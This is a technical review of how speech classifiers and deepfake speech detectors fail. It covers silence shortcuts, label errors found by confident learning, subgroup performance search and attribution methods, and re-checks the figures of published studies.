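### What four seconds of silence did

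Rubio and colleagues set each detector's threshold on unaltered recordings, kept it fixed, and calculated the relative change in detection cost:

δ = (cost on altered recordings − cost on unaltered recordings) / cost on unaltered recordings

They used the competition's 2019 settings, which assume that 5% of recordings are fake and penalize accepting a fake ten times as heavily as rejecting a genuine speaker. With the usual scaling, the total penalty is about F + 1.9R, where F is the share of fakes accepted and R is the share of genuine recordings rejected. The penalty is 1 for a detector that accepts everything and 1.9 for one that rejects everything.

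All the detectors used XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, as their speech encoder. They differed in augmentation, which alters training recordings at random so that a model depends less on incidental properties. Standard augmentation added distortion and noise. Heavy augmentation also trimmed silences, added echo and background noise, simulated codecs and blanked out short stretches. The table shows the effect of adding four seconds of zeros to the start of the 2019 test recordings. The costs on altered recordings are calculated from the published values of δ and are approximate, because the costs on unaltered recordings are rounded.

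| Augmentation and training data | Cost, unaltered | Cost, silence before fakes | δ, silence before fakes | Cost, silence before all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2019 | 0.004 | 0.26 | +63.73 | 0.26 |
| Heavy, 2019 | 0.203 | 0.30 | +0.49 | 0.18 |
| Standard, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 0.006 | 0.10 | +15.60 | 0.10 |
| Heavy, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 0.261 | 0.20 | −0.22 | 0.52 |

Rubio and colleagues conclude that the standard detectors rely on silence, which looks right. Their claim that heavy augmentation removed the dependency completely is too strong. The ratio of 64 is so large mainly because the unaltered cost is only 0.004. In absolute terms, silence raised the cost by about 0.26 for the standard 2019 detector and 0.10 for the heavily augmented one, which means they accepted about 26 and 10 percentage points more fakes. Augmentation therefore reduced the response to silence by a little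 over half.

For the heavily augmented detector trained on both datasets, however, adding silence before the fakes lowered the cost, while adding it before all recordings doubled the cost to 0.52, because the detector rejected about 16 percentage points more of the genuine ones. With white noise instead of zeros, the cost reached 0.91. This detector was clearly sensitive to the edit, but in the opposite direction from a detector using the shortcut, which would take a long opening silence as a sign of genuine speech.

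The direction of the change is good evidence that the standard detector uses the shortcut, since adding silence made it accept fakes. Adding silence to every 2021 test recording even lowered its detection cost by 20%, because it accepted genuine recordings that it had previously rejected. An edit that only damaged the recordings would be unlikely to correct errors.

Rubio and colleagues also compared the detectors' internal vectors before and after the edit to test more directly whether the representation depends on silence. They report that the vectors for genuine and fake recordings moved closer together in the standard detectors. However, the sign of the change has opposite meanings in the figure caption and the text, so this result is hard to use.

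### Side effects of the edit

Rubio and colleagues used fixed-length training inputs of 64,600 samples, just over four seconds, but do not state how they cut the lengthened test recordings. If the detector kept only the first 64,600 samples, four seconds of opening silence would leave 0.04 seconds of the original recording, and the missing speech would explain the higher cost.

The costs make such a complete displacement unlikely. A detector that receives nearly the same input for both classes accepts the same share of each, so R = 1 − F and its cost is 1.9 − 0.9F, which is at least 1. With silence before all recordings, the standard detector's cost was 0.26, so it could still tell most fakes from genuine speech.

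The added silence may still have displaced some of the speech. *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) describes a detector that keeps only the middle four seconds of each long test recording. If four seconds of silence were added to the start of a three-second recording, this detector would cut off half of the speech. Adding half a second of silence instead would greatly reduce the problem.

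Added silence can also change how a network represents the remaining speech. The first layer of WavLM Base, another speech encoder, rescales its values using their mean and variance over the whole clip, including any padding. Elabid and Arar padded 500 training recordings with zeros up to four seconds. This changed the fourth-layer vectors for the original part by an average of 31% of their size. They did not test XLS-R, which may normalise its input differently.

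An unfamiliar edit may increase a model's errors even if the model never learned the shortcut being tested. In *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019) studied a dataset of genuine speech and simulated replays of it through a loudspeaker, in which the replays ended with longer silences. They trained a simple statistical model on recordings without the final silence. Its equal error rate was 41% on test recordings without the silence and 55% on recordings with it. The error rate was higher with the silence even though the model could not have learned from its training data that a long final silence indicates a fake.

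A fixed threshold can also mislead, because the edit may shift all the scores without making the classes harder to separate. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) edited the encoder's vectors instead of the audio, replacing most of the content of silences with an average of natural silence. At its old threshold, the AASIST detector then accepted 99.99% of the fakes. But its equal error rate rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%, so with a new threshold it would still have caught about 95% of them. A second detector, CA-MHFA, hardly changed on either measure. Reporting the equal error rate next to the fixed-threshold result would show how much of a change comes from shifted scores.

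### Training a second model without the cue

A second model, trained without the suspected cue, helps show whether an edit removes more than that cue. If the edit removes evidence that any detector needs, both models should get worse. If it removes only the cue, the second model's accuracy should hardly change.

Elabid and Arar made this comparison with WavLM Base, which has twelve main layers. They kept the encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer, once with unaltered recordings and once with the silence trimmed from both ends. The table gives equal error rates in per cent for layer 4 on the 2019 test set.

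| Trained on | Tested on unaltered recordings | Tested on trimmed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 1.48 | 7.75 |
| Trimmed recordings | 5.37 | 5.99 |

Trimming the test recordings raised the error of the classifier trained with silence by 6.3 points and that of the classifier trained without it by 0.6 points. Across all twelve layers, the increase ranged from 6.3 to 19.9 points for classifiers trained with silence and from 0.1 to 4.1 points for those trained without it. Speech lost in trimming therefore can't explain most of the added error.

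Researchers often rank an encoder's layers by error rate to find out which ones represent signs that speech is synthetic. Elabid and Arar tested whether the ranking changes when silence is removed from the recordings. On the 2019 test set, 52 of the 66 pairs of layers kept their order and 14 reversed it, which gives a Kendall's τ of (52 − 14)/66 = 0.58. Layer 5 remained the best, but layer 1 fell from sixth place to last as its equal error rate rose from 3.15% to 15.97%. Testing only unaltered recordings would therefore have overstated how much the first layers represent about synthetic speech.

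It is hard to remove all the silence without also removing speech. Elabid and Arar trimmed sound at the edges that was more than 40 decibels quieter than the loudest part. A classifier using only measurements of the remaining silence still had an equal error rate of 33 to 36%. At a stricter threshold of 15 decibels, layer 6 performed best, but trimming removed a median of 54% of each genuine recording, probably including quiet speech.

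Cutting out the pauses within speech is riskier because it also disrupts the rhythm of the speech and creates a join at every pause. When Zhang and colleagues removed every silent frame from the test recordings, AASIST's equal error rate rose from 1.59% to 23.8%, and retraining on recordings cut in the same way lowered it only to 21.0%. They conclude that current detectors can't work effectively without silence, but the cuts themselves may have caused some of the errors. Another network's error was 8.7% instead of 20.1% when a coarser silence detector left more of the pauses in place. The remaining silence may have helped, as Zhang and colleagues believe, or the cuts may have damaged the speech less.

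### A shortcut or a change of recording conditions?

A detector may also fail because the new recordings have passed through a telephone line, which is a change in C_i in Rubio and colleagues' diagram. The line can harm even a detector that relies only on marks of synthesis, because it may distort or hide them. A shortcut harms a detector only if the detector has learned it and its association with the label changes.

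Rubio and colleagues therefore compared how much the same change worsened the results of different detectors. The 2021 dataset contains fakes from the same systems as before, passed through telephone and internet codecs. The codecs raised detection costs by similar proportions in the standard and heavily augmented detectors, for example by 81% and 68%. Rubio and colleagues contrast this with the effect of silence, which differed between these detectors by a factor of about a hundred.

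Most of that factor again comes from dividing by 0.004. On the 2021 recordings, adding silence before the fakes raised the costs by 57% (from 0.302) and 29% (from 0.442). Silence still affected the two costs more unevenly than the codecs did, but the larger increase was about twice the smaller.

Even if an alteration reduces every detector's accuracy equally, the detectors may share a shortcut. When Staněk and colleagues reduced the difference between loud and quiet parts of the recordings, the equal error rates of their three detectors rose by 2.4 to 3.3 points. With the decision thresholds unchanged, the detectors mainly rejected more genuine recordings. They had all been trained on the same dataset, which could have taught each of them to treat a small difference in loudness as a sign that a recording is synthetic.

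Filtering also gives ambiguous results. Removing the frequencies below 2 kHz from all recordings raised the cost of the heavily augmented 2019 detector to 1.83, close to the cost of rejecting everything. Rubio and colleagues attribute this to the loss of legitimate evidence, which is plausible because much of the information in speech lies below 2 kHz. But δ can't show whether a frequency band contained a shortcut or marks of synthesis, so the interpretation depends on the tester's prior knowledge of speech.

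### More data, more augmentation and a silence control

Adding training data does not remove a shortcut if the new data contain the same bias. If two datasets have the same proportion of fakes, and long opening silences are four times as common in genuine recordings as in fakes in each, combining the datasets leaves that ratio unchanged. The model just gets more examples of the same association. The training part of ASVspoof 5 keeps differences in silence and loudness that its organisers removed from the test part, and adding it to the 2019 data increased both differences.

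Rubio and colleagues infer that expanding a dataset in this way strengthens the shortcut, but their results only partly support this. With the extra data, silence before the fakes raised the standard detector's cost by about 0.09 instead of 0.26, so the dependency weakened but did not disappear. However, the detector became more sensitive to noise. Adding strong noise to all recordings raised its cost to about 0.30, compared with 0.02 for the detector trained on the 2019 data alone. The detector may have learned from the larger dataset to rely on loudness or background level.

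Randomly trimming silences during training, a form of augmentation, can weaken the association. The heavily augmented 2019 detector had a cost of 0.203 on unaltered recordings, about fifty times that of the standard detector. Part of the increase may come from losing the shortcut. But the heavy augmentation combined several changes, and Rubio and colleagues did not test trimming alone.

Elabid and Arar also tested their classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. The silence cue is reversed in this collection, where the median opening silence is 0.24 seconds in fakes and zero in genuine recordings. Trimming both the training and the test recordings lowered the equal error rate at layer 5 from 20.4% to 16.5% on In-the-Wild, but raised it from 1.4% to 5.0% on the 2019 test set.

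Some developers now guard against the shortcut. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) includes test sets that contain only speech segments. *STOPA* (2025) presents a collection of synthetic speech whose silences, peak levels, durations and energy were checked before release.

Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, used a silence detector as a control. Their system adds the scores of five small networks, each trained to recognise one known flaw of synthetic speech, such as a jumping pitch or a distorted phase. Each score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the measured features are in a fake than in a genuine recording, so a positive score supports "fake" and a negative one "genuine".

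On the 2019 test set, the five networks together had an equal error rate of 19.76%. Negroni and colleagues then added a sixth network that received only measurements of silence duration, and the rate fell to about 12%. They interpret the improvement as a sign of the shortcut, since the new network had no information about the speech. For fakes from one system that combines Tacotron 2 and WaveRNN, the average scores of the original five networks added up to −0.48, which slightly favours "genuine". The silence network's average score was 2.27, enough to change the total to "fake".

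## Which errors are real, and where do they gather?

An intervention can test a cue that someone already suspects. A developer who has only a list of misclassified recordings should first listen to them, because some of the labels may be wrong.

Wrong labels make up a larger share of a classifier's apparent errors as the classifier improves. Suppose 1% of a test set's labels are wrong and a classifier outputs the true word for all of those recordings. Soomro and colleagues' classifier disagreed with 17.25% of its test labels, so wrong labels would account for about 6% of its apparent errors. For a classifier that disagrees with only 2% of the labels, they would account for half.

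*Joint Learning of Word and Label Embeddings for Sequence Labelling* (2019) reports a manual check of 120 French utterances in which a system gave at least one word the wrong role. About 8% of the word errors were mistakes in the reference labels. In "deux cent vingt-six, euh", for example, the annotator labelled the hesitation "euh" as part of the number, while the system correctly left it out. Another 17% of the errors arose because annotators labelled similar words inconsistently.

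### Confident learning

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) is a method for choosing which labels to check. It starts from the probability that a model gives each possible label for each recording. The model must not have trained on that recording, or it may have memorised the label. Developers therefore use cross-validation. For example, they divide the data into five parts, train a model on four, apply it to the fifth, and repeat this for each part.

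The method then sets a threshold for each word. For word j, the threshold is the average probability of j over the n_j recordings labelled j:

t_j = (1/n_j) Σ p(j)

A recording counts as a likely "three" if its probability of "three" reaches the threshold for "three". If it reaches the thresholds of several words, the most probable one counts. Here is an invented example with six recordings:

| Recording | Label | p("tree") | p("three") |
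|---|---|---|---|
| A | "tree" | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| B | "tree" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C | "tree" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| D | "three" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| E | "three" | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| F | "three" | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The threshold is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.10)/3 = 0.60 for "tree" and (0.90 + 0.75 + 0.45)/3 = 0.70 for "three". Recording C is labelled "tree", but the model gives "three" a probability of 0.90, above the threshold of 0.70, so the method counts C as a mislabelled "three". The model also disagrees with the label of F, but it gives "tree" a probability of only 0.55, below the threshold of 0.60, so the method does not count F as a label error.

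The method also uses the counts to estimate that one label in six is wrong. One of the three recordings labelled "tree" seems to be a "three". D and E keep their labels, and the method assumes that F, which reached neither threshold, follows the same pattern.

The calculation assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true word. It can account for annotators who confuse "tree" with "three" more often than with "seven", but not for annotators who make more mistakes on noisy clips or unfamiliar accents, as they probably do in speech data.

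A bigger weakness is that the model learns from the labels it is used to check. If annotators make the same mistake often enough, the model learns it, and its predictions match the wrong labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, a 2026 audit of a collection of scanned documents, shows how many errors this can hide. Seven annotators reviewed labels over about two years and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 2.0 to 6.0% and found only 10.5 to 22.8% of the wrong labels.

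Tests with artificial errors can make confident learning look better than it is. In *Representation-Based Data Quality Audits for Audio*, Gonzalez-Jimenez, Gröger and colleagues (2025) measured its average precision, which is 1 if a ranked list places all the label errors at the top. It scored 0.884 when they gave random wrong labels to about 5% of the clips in a collection of environmental sounds, but 0.207 on GTZAN, a music collection with documented labelling mistakes.

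Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues also tried SelfClean, which ranks a recording as suspicious if its vector is closer to recordings with other labels than to those with its own. It scored slightly worse than confident learning on GTZAN (0.182) but much better on recordings of industrial pumps (0.750 against 0.476). A developer can't know in advance which method will work better on a new dataset, so a random sample of unflagged recordings is worth checking too.

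### What audits of audio data have found

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied confident learning to ten popular datasets. The only audio dataset was AudioSet, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips labeled with the sounds in them. The method flagged 307 of the 20,371 test clips. Five paid workers then judged each flagged clip, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. This confirmed 275 errors, or 1.35% of the test set.

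In AudioSet, 90% of the flagged labels were errors, compared with an average of 51% across the ten datasets. But the 1.35% error rate is a minimum, because nobody checked the 20,064 unflagged clips. When experts checked a sample of unflagged pictures from the image dataset ImageNet, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimated error rate from 6% to about 20%. In more than half of those cases, the label was correct but another label also applied.

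Checking a random sample avoids this gap. For *VGGSounder* (2025), four researchers labelled random clips from the test set of VGGSound, a collection of ten-second videos, and settled differences by majority vote. For 24.46% of the clips, their labels did not include the original one. The contrast with AudioSet's 1.35% shows that a low count of confirmed errors is weak evidence that labels are accurate, but because the datasets differ, it does not measure how many errors confident learning misses.

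*AudioSet-R* (2025) introduces new AudioSet labels made with the help of language models. A classifier trained on the original labels scored about one percentage point higher on the relabelled validation set. The paper presents this as a sign of better labels, but it could also mean that labels written by one model are easier for another to predict.

Audits of transcribed speech have also found many errors. VoxPopuli, a widely used test of speech recognition, consists of speeches from the European Parliament. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, transcribed its English test recordings with four models and flagged the 1,113 places where all four disagreed with the reference transcript. These places affected 40% of the recordings and about 3% of the words. In a subset that people had checked, 93% of the flagged corrections matched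 the human ones.

In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird describe a VoxPopuli recording in which the speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript leaves out "Thank you". Six of eleven models left it out too. When the researchers synthesised the same sentence in a generic voice, all eleven included the words. The six models could therefore transcribe them, and had probably learned to follow the conventions of VoxPopuli's transcripts when a recording sounded like VoxPopuli. The models with the lowest word error rates were also the most likely to reproduce mistakes in the references.

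An audit using any of those six models would have missed this error, because the model's output matches the reference. Requiring four models to agree reduces false alarms, but it also misses any mistake that even one of the four reproduces.

Correcting reference transcripts can change a score considerably. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) corrected the transcripts of a well-known test set and changed the scoring rules, which lowered the record word error rate for a research system to 2.3%. That figure reflects both changes, so it does not show how much the corrections contributed.

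In some datasets the reference is the text that the speaker was supposed to read, and speakers don't always keep to it. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares the output of dictation systems with both the script and what the speakers said. For Google's Gemini, extra words made up 3.7% of the total when measured against the script, but only 1.6% against the spoken words. For ElevenLabs the figure fell from 8.1% to 5.7%, so most of its extra words were real errors. The labels in Speech Commands also began as prompts, so they may also differ from what was said.

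### When listeners disagree

Some recordings are so unclear that careful listeners give different answers. Suppose 80% of listeners hear "three" in a clip and 20% hear "tree", and the label comes from one listener chosen at random. A classifier does best by outputting "three", which will match the label 80% of the time. If a tenth of the test set is such clips and the rest are clear, the highest expected accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 98%. A much higher score would suggest that the classifier had learned something about the annotators or the dataset.

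Warden's checks removed many such clips from Speech Commands. This raises the achievable accuracy but also makes the test set easier than everyday speech.

Transcribers disagree more about some speakers' recordings than others'. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) compared requests to Amazon's voice assistant from two groups of US postal areas. In the first group, at least 75% of each area's residents belonged to one unnamed census category. The second group was all other areas. Three people transcribed each request independently. All three transcripts differed for 26.2% of requests from the first group and 16.9% from the second. Two matched and one differed for 33.4% of requests from the first group and 32.2% from the second.

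These figures give the rate at which two randomly chosen transcribers disagree. Every pair disagrees when all three transcripts differ (26.2% of cases in the selected areas), and two of the three pairs disagree when only two transcripts match (33.4%). The rate is 26.2 + ⅔ × 33.4 = 48.5% for the selected areas and 38.4% for the others. Dheram and colleagues give the same formula, but their published rates of 37.3% and 27.6% correspond to a factor of ⅓ instead of ⅔.

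The speech recogniser also made more errors on requests from the selected areas. Some of the difference may come from worse reference transcripts, since the transcribers found these requests harder too. When a group of speakers has a high error rate, their labels are therefore worth checking again.

### Searching for subgroups

Once the developer has set aside the wrong labels, the remaining errors may be concentrated in certain kinds of recording. Checking one property at a time can miss a problem that appears only with a combination of properties, such as the speaker's gender and fast speech. *Towards Comprehensive Subgroup Performance Analysis in Speech Models* (Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to search these combinations automatically.

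They begin with metadata, which are descriptions of each recording. Some come with the dataset, such as the speaker's age and gender or the meaning of a command. Others can be calculated, such as the number of words, the speaking rate and the length of silences. They divide each numerical property into low, medium and high ranges, each containing about a third of the recordings.

A subgroup consists of all recordings that share a combination of these values, for example {gender = female, speaking rate = high}. Koudounas and colleagues require a subgroup's support, meaning its share of the dataset, to be at least 3%. This makes the search manageable because adding a property never makes a subgroup larger. If a combination falls below 3%, the program can skip every longer combination that contains it. On Fluent Speech Commands, a dataset of spoken instructions for a smart home, the program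 examined 47,736 subgroups in less than two seconds.

The divergence of subgroup I is the difference between a model's performance on the subgroup and on the whole dataset:

Δ(I) = f(I) − f(all)

A negative divergence in accuracy means that the model does worse on the subgroup, while for word error rate a positive divergence does. These are the worst subgroups that Koudounas and colleagues found for the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0:

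| Dataset and measure | Overall | Worst subgroup | Subgroup score | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, word error rate | 6.06% | Short, fast utterances by women, few pauses | 17.30% | 4.16 |
| Fluent Speech Commands, accuracy | 91.72% | Men aged 22–40, fast speech, long silences, no location in the command | 60.50% | 7.05 |
| SLURP, accuracy | 86.86% | Requests labelled "quirky" | 67.37% | 10.27 |
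| IEMOCAP, accuracy | 74.66% | Happy speech with low activation | 44.74% | 7.37 |

LibriSpeech contains audiobooks, SLURP contains requests to a home assistant, and IEMOCAP contains acted emotional speech. On LibriSpeech, the corresponding subgroup of men had a word error rate of 9.89%. On Fluent Speech Commands, by contrast, the worst subgroup consisted of men, and accuracy rose to about 91% in the matching subgroup of women. Koudounas and colleagues found much smaller divergences when they looked at single properties, except on SLURP, where one property was enough to describe the worst subgroup.

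Labeling problems may partly explain the SLURP result. *Contrastive Learning for Improving ASR Robustness in Spoken Language Understanding* (2022) reports that a manual inspection found wrong and ambiguous labels, and "quirky" sounds like a category that annotators could easily interpret differently.

The last column is Welch's t, which compares the divergence with the variation one would expect by chance. For a subgroup with mean m₁, variance s₁² and n₁ recordings, and a full dataset with m₂, s₂² and n₂, it is

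t = |m₁ − m₂| / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

For accuracy p, the variance is p(1 − p). The accuracy of the worst subgroup in Fluent Speech Commands is consistent with 72 correct recordings out of 119. The subgroup's divergence is 0.312, and the denominator of t is √(0.605 × 0.395/119 + 0.917 × 0.083/3,793) = 0.045, so t is about 6.9, close to the published 7.05. Koudounas and colleagues treat any t above 2 as statistically significant.

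### Dividing the divergence among properties

A subgroup with five properties may owe most of its divergence to one or two of them. Koudounas and colleagues estimate each property's share with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the properties one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in divergence when the property in question joins. For property i in subgroup I,

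s(i) = Σ |J|! (|I| − |J| − 1)! / |I|! × [Δ(J ∪ i) − Δ(J)]

where the sum covers every set J of the other properties, including the empty set, and |J| is the number of properties in J.

Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 2 points below average for men, 10 below for fast speech and 30 below for fast speech by men. Adding "men" first changes the divergence from 0 to −2. Adding it after "fast speech" changes the divergence from −10 to −30, a drop of 20. The Shapley value for "men" is the average of these two changes, (−2 − 20)/2 = −11. For "fast speech", the changes are −10 and −28, and the average is −19. The two values add up to −30, the divergence for fast speech by men.

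The separate divergences of −2 and −10 add up to −12, so the remaining −18 comes from the combination. The Shapley value splits this equally, adding −9 to each property's own divergence. A value of −11 for "men" therefore doesn't mean that the classifier is 11 points worse for men in general, or that it would improve by 11 points if the same words came from women.

In Fluent Speech Commands, short duration, few words and fast speech lowered accuracy on average across all the subgroups. This average is a global version of the Shapley value, and it shows which properties matter across the dataset. Researchers also use the same formula for a different purpose, to score parts of a single recording.

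### A better model with a worse subgroup

The same search can compare two models. Koudounas and colleagues replaced the smaller wav2vec 2.0 with a version about three times its size, and accuracy on Fluent Speech Commands rose from 91.72% to 93.17%. Accuracy rose much more, from 75.63% to 98.32%, on short, slow commands to increase something that named no location. But it fell from 96.77% to 75.81% on commands to activate something that were spoken slowly by men, which is consistent with a drop from 120 to 94 correct recordings out of 124.

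The larger model did worse in 31.89% of all subgroups. That share is hard to interpret because the subgroups overlap, so a few dozen recordings can lower accuracy in hundreds of subgroups.

Something other than model size may have caused the drop. Koudounas and colleagues used one published copy of each model for this dataset, and two copies of the same model can differ if their training began with different random weights. Training several copies of each size would show whether the larger model consistently does worse on these commands. The drop still matters to a developer choosing between the two finished models, whatever its cause.

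### Groups without metadata

This kind of search can find only subgroups that the metadata describe. In Speech Commands, for example, a developer could search by loudness, noise level and word length, but not by accent. *Houston we have a Divergence* (Koudounas and Giobergia, 2024) used such measurements for recordings from NASA's Apollo missions and added the speaker's identity where the archive provided it.

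Dheram and colleagues grouped speakers by voice, without using any description of them. They turned the opening words of each request into a speaker embedding, a vector that is similar for similar voices, and averaged the vectors for each speaker. They then used k-means clustering to sort the speakers into 50 groups, repeatedly assigning each speaker to the group with the nearest average and recalculating the averages until they stopped changing. They ranked the groups by the speech recogniser's confidence scores, which don't require transcripts, and selected the lowest 10%.

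The gap is the relative increase in word error rate over everyone else, so a rise from 10% to 15% would be a gap of 50%. The gap was 65.0% for the selected voices and 41.7% for the selected postal areas. The voices also covered 10% of the data, compared with 0.8% for the postal areas. The figures come from different datasets, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the voice clusters clearly captured a substantial problem. However, nobody knows what the voices in a cluster have in common until someone listens to them.

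Researchers in computer vision call this kind of search error-slice discovery. One method, Domino, clusters pictures by their content and the classifier's output. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a version of Domino to chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, dividing each collection into 15 groups. Among the X-rays, they found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most had about 90%. Grouping by 20 kinds of metadata, such as age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low.

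In the skin photographs, the classifier was only 5% accurate on one group of 721 harmless and 17 malignant lesions. The clustering method may partly explain this. Because it uses the classifier's output, it can group together pictures that the classifier labels "malignant". Malignant lesions are rare in this collection, so most of those pictures will be false alarms. A speech developer who clusters wake-word detections could get a group with similarly low accuracy for the same reason.

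Bissoto and colleagues have stronger evidence from an experiment in which they knew what caused the performance gaps. They added two artificial marks to the X-rays so that each mark tended to appear with the disease. An analysis that used information about only one mark missed the larger gaps caused by the other. The clustering used no information about either mark but found groups that matched those gaps.

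Many newer methods also describe each group in words, often using a separate model that links pictures to text. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue in *CB-SLICE* (2026) that such a description may have little to do with how the classifier reached its output. They use a concept bottleneck model, which predicts properties that people can name and then chooses a label from those predictions alone. For a skin lesion, the properties might include asymmetry and dark skin.

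CB-SLICE changes the predicted properties one at a time to find those that most influence the misclassified examples, then clusters the examples by the model's scores for these properties. This describes the errors using properties the classifier relied on. But it requires a model that predicts such properties and classifies from them, and usually training examples labeled for each property, so a developer can't apply it directly to an ordinary spoken-command classifier.

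### How far to trust a subgroup

A threshold of t = 2 is too low for a search through thousands of subgroups. Even if a model performed equally well on every kind of recording, about 4.6% of the comparisons would exceed it by chance. For the 47,736 subgroups in Fluent Speech Commands, that is nearly 2,200 false findings.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false finding to 5% by testing each comparison at 5% divided by the number of comparisons. This requires a t of about 4.9 for Fluent Speech Commands and 4.3 for LibriSpeech, where the search covered 2,414 subgroups. The subgroup of young men (t = 7.05) passes easily, the drop in the larger model (t = 4.92) is at the limit, and the short, fast utterances by women (t = 4.16) fall just short. The correction is stricter than necessary when subgroups overlap, so the result for women may well be real, but the evidence is weaker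 than the published threshold suggests.

The Apollo study gives more reason for caution. The medium-sized English version of Whisper had a word error rate of 80.0% overall and 83.0% in its worst subgroup, with t = 2.41. A search through many subgroups could easily produce a t-value that high by chance.

Choosing the worst of many subgroups also exaggerates its divergence, because chance errors helped make it the worst. A developer can correct for this by finding the worst subgroup in one half of the test recordings and measuring its divergence in the other half. Bissoto and colleagues similarly formed their groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another.

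The search can still miss small groups. In Fluent Speech Commands, a minimum support of 3% is 114 recordings, so the search will never report an accent that makes up 1% of the data. Lowering the minimum would include that accent but add many more comparisons, each with less data. Welch's test also treats every recording as independent. If most of the 119 recordings in the worst subgroup came from two or three speakers, the result might reflect those speakers more than young men who talk fast in general.

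Even after finding a reliable subgroup, the developer knows only where the errors occur, not why. Short, fast utterances give the model less sound per word and fewer neighbouring words to help identify an unclear one. They may also contain rarer words, or come from a few readers with poor microphones. Each possible cause needs a different fix, and collecting more fast speech would address only some of them. To test the effect of speaking rate, the developer could slow down the same recordings without changing their pitch and count how many errors disappear. They could then speed up recordings that the model transcribed correctly and check whether errors appear.

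## Which part of a recording led to the wrong label?

An attribution method scores each part of a recording by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. The parts may be single cells of the spectrogram, stretches of time or whole words. If the classifier labels a recording of "three" as "tree", high scores at the start of the word would point to the "th", while high scores in the silence after the word would suggest that the classifier is using a shortcut. Researchers developed most of these methods for photographs, and applying them to sound raises additional problems.

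### Removing parts of the recording

The simplest method is occlusion. The tester silences one part of the recording x, runs the classifier again and notes how far the score S of a label falls:

r_i = S(x) − S(x without part i)

A positive value means that the part supported the label. Occlusion requires one run per part and no access to the network's weights.

Occlusion fails when a recording contains the same evidence twice. The word "six" has a hiss at the start and another at the end. Suppose a classifier gives "six" a score of 2 if at least one hiss is present and 0 if neither is. Removing only one hiss leaves the score at 2, so occlusion gives each an importance of 0, even though the classifier can't recognise the word when both are removed.

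Shapley values solve this problem. Koudounas and colleagues used them to divide a subgroup's divergence among its properties. Here, if both hisses are missing, restoring the opening one first raises the score from 0 to 2, while restoring it second changes nothing, so its average contribution over the two orders is 1. The final hiss also gets 1, and the two values add up to the full score of 2.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes one run of the model for every combination of parts. Two parts have 4 combinations and ten words have 1,024, but the 3,920 cells of a 98-by-40 spectrogram have far too many to run. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values from fewer runs.

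LIME also removes random combinations of parts, then fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. If m_i is 1 when part i is present and 0 when it is missing, the formula is

S ≈ w_0 + Σ w_i m_i

and the weight w_i is the attribution of part i. LIME usually gives more influence to combinations that are close to the original recording. If all four combinations for "six" count equally, the best fit is 0.5 + m_1 + m_2, so each hiss again gets 1. However, this formula gives 2.5 for the full recording instead of 2, because a sum of separate contributions can't express that either hiss is enough.

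### Tracing the score back through the network

A developer who has the network's weights can calculate attributions without removing any part of the input. The gradient ∂S/∂x_i is the rate at which the score S changes as input value x_i increases. One backward pass through the network, as in training, gives this gradient for every cell of the spectrogram.

The gradient describes only how the score responds to very small changes in the input. Let a and b be the strengths of the two hisses in "six", each between 0 and 1, and let the score be 2 × min(1, a + b). When both hisses are at full strength, making either one slightly weaker leaves the score at 2, so the gradients for a and b are both 0.

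Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline x′, such as silence, to the recording:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As the two hisses grow together from silence, the gradient for each is 2 until they reach half strength and 0 after that. Each gradient averages 1, so each hiss gets an attribution of 1, the same as its Shapley value. The attributions always add up to S(x) − S(x′).

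The choice of baseline can hide a shortcut. If the baseline is silence, x_i − x′_i is 0 wherever the recording is silent, so the attribution there is also 0, even if the classifier relies on that silence. Occlusion with silence misses the shortcut too, since replacing silence with silence changes nothing.

Grad-CAM works with the output of a convolutional layer, usually the last, instead of the input. If A^k_ij is the value of filter k at position (i, j), and the layer has Z positions, the map L is

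α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

The average gradient α_k measures how strongly filter k supports the label. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so the map shows only evidence for the label. The map is coarse because the last layer has few positions. If the network has shrunk a 98-by-40 spectrogram eightfold in each direction, one position covers about 80 milliseconds, which may be most of a "th". The variant LayerCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient instead of the filter's average, so it can use earlier layers, which have finer detail.

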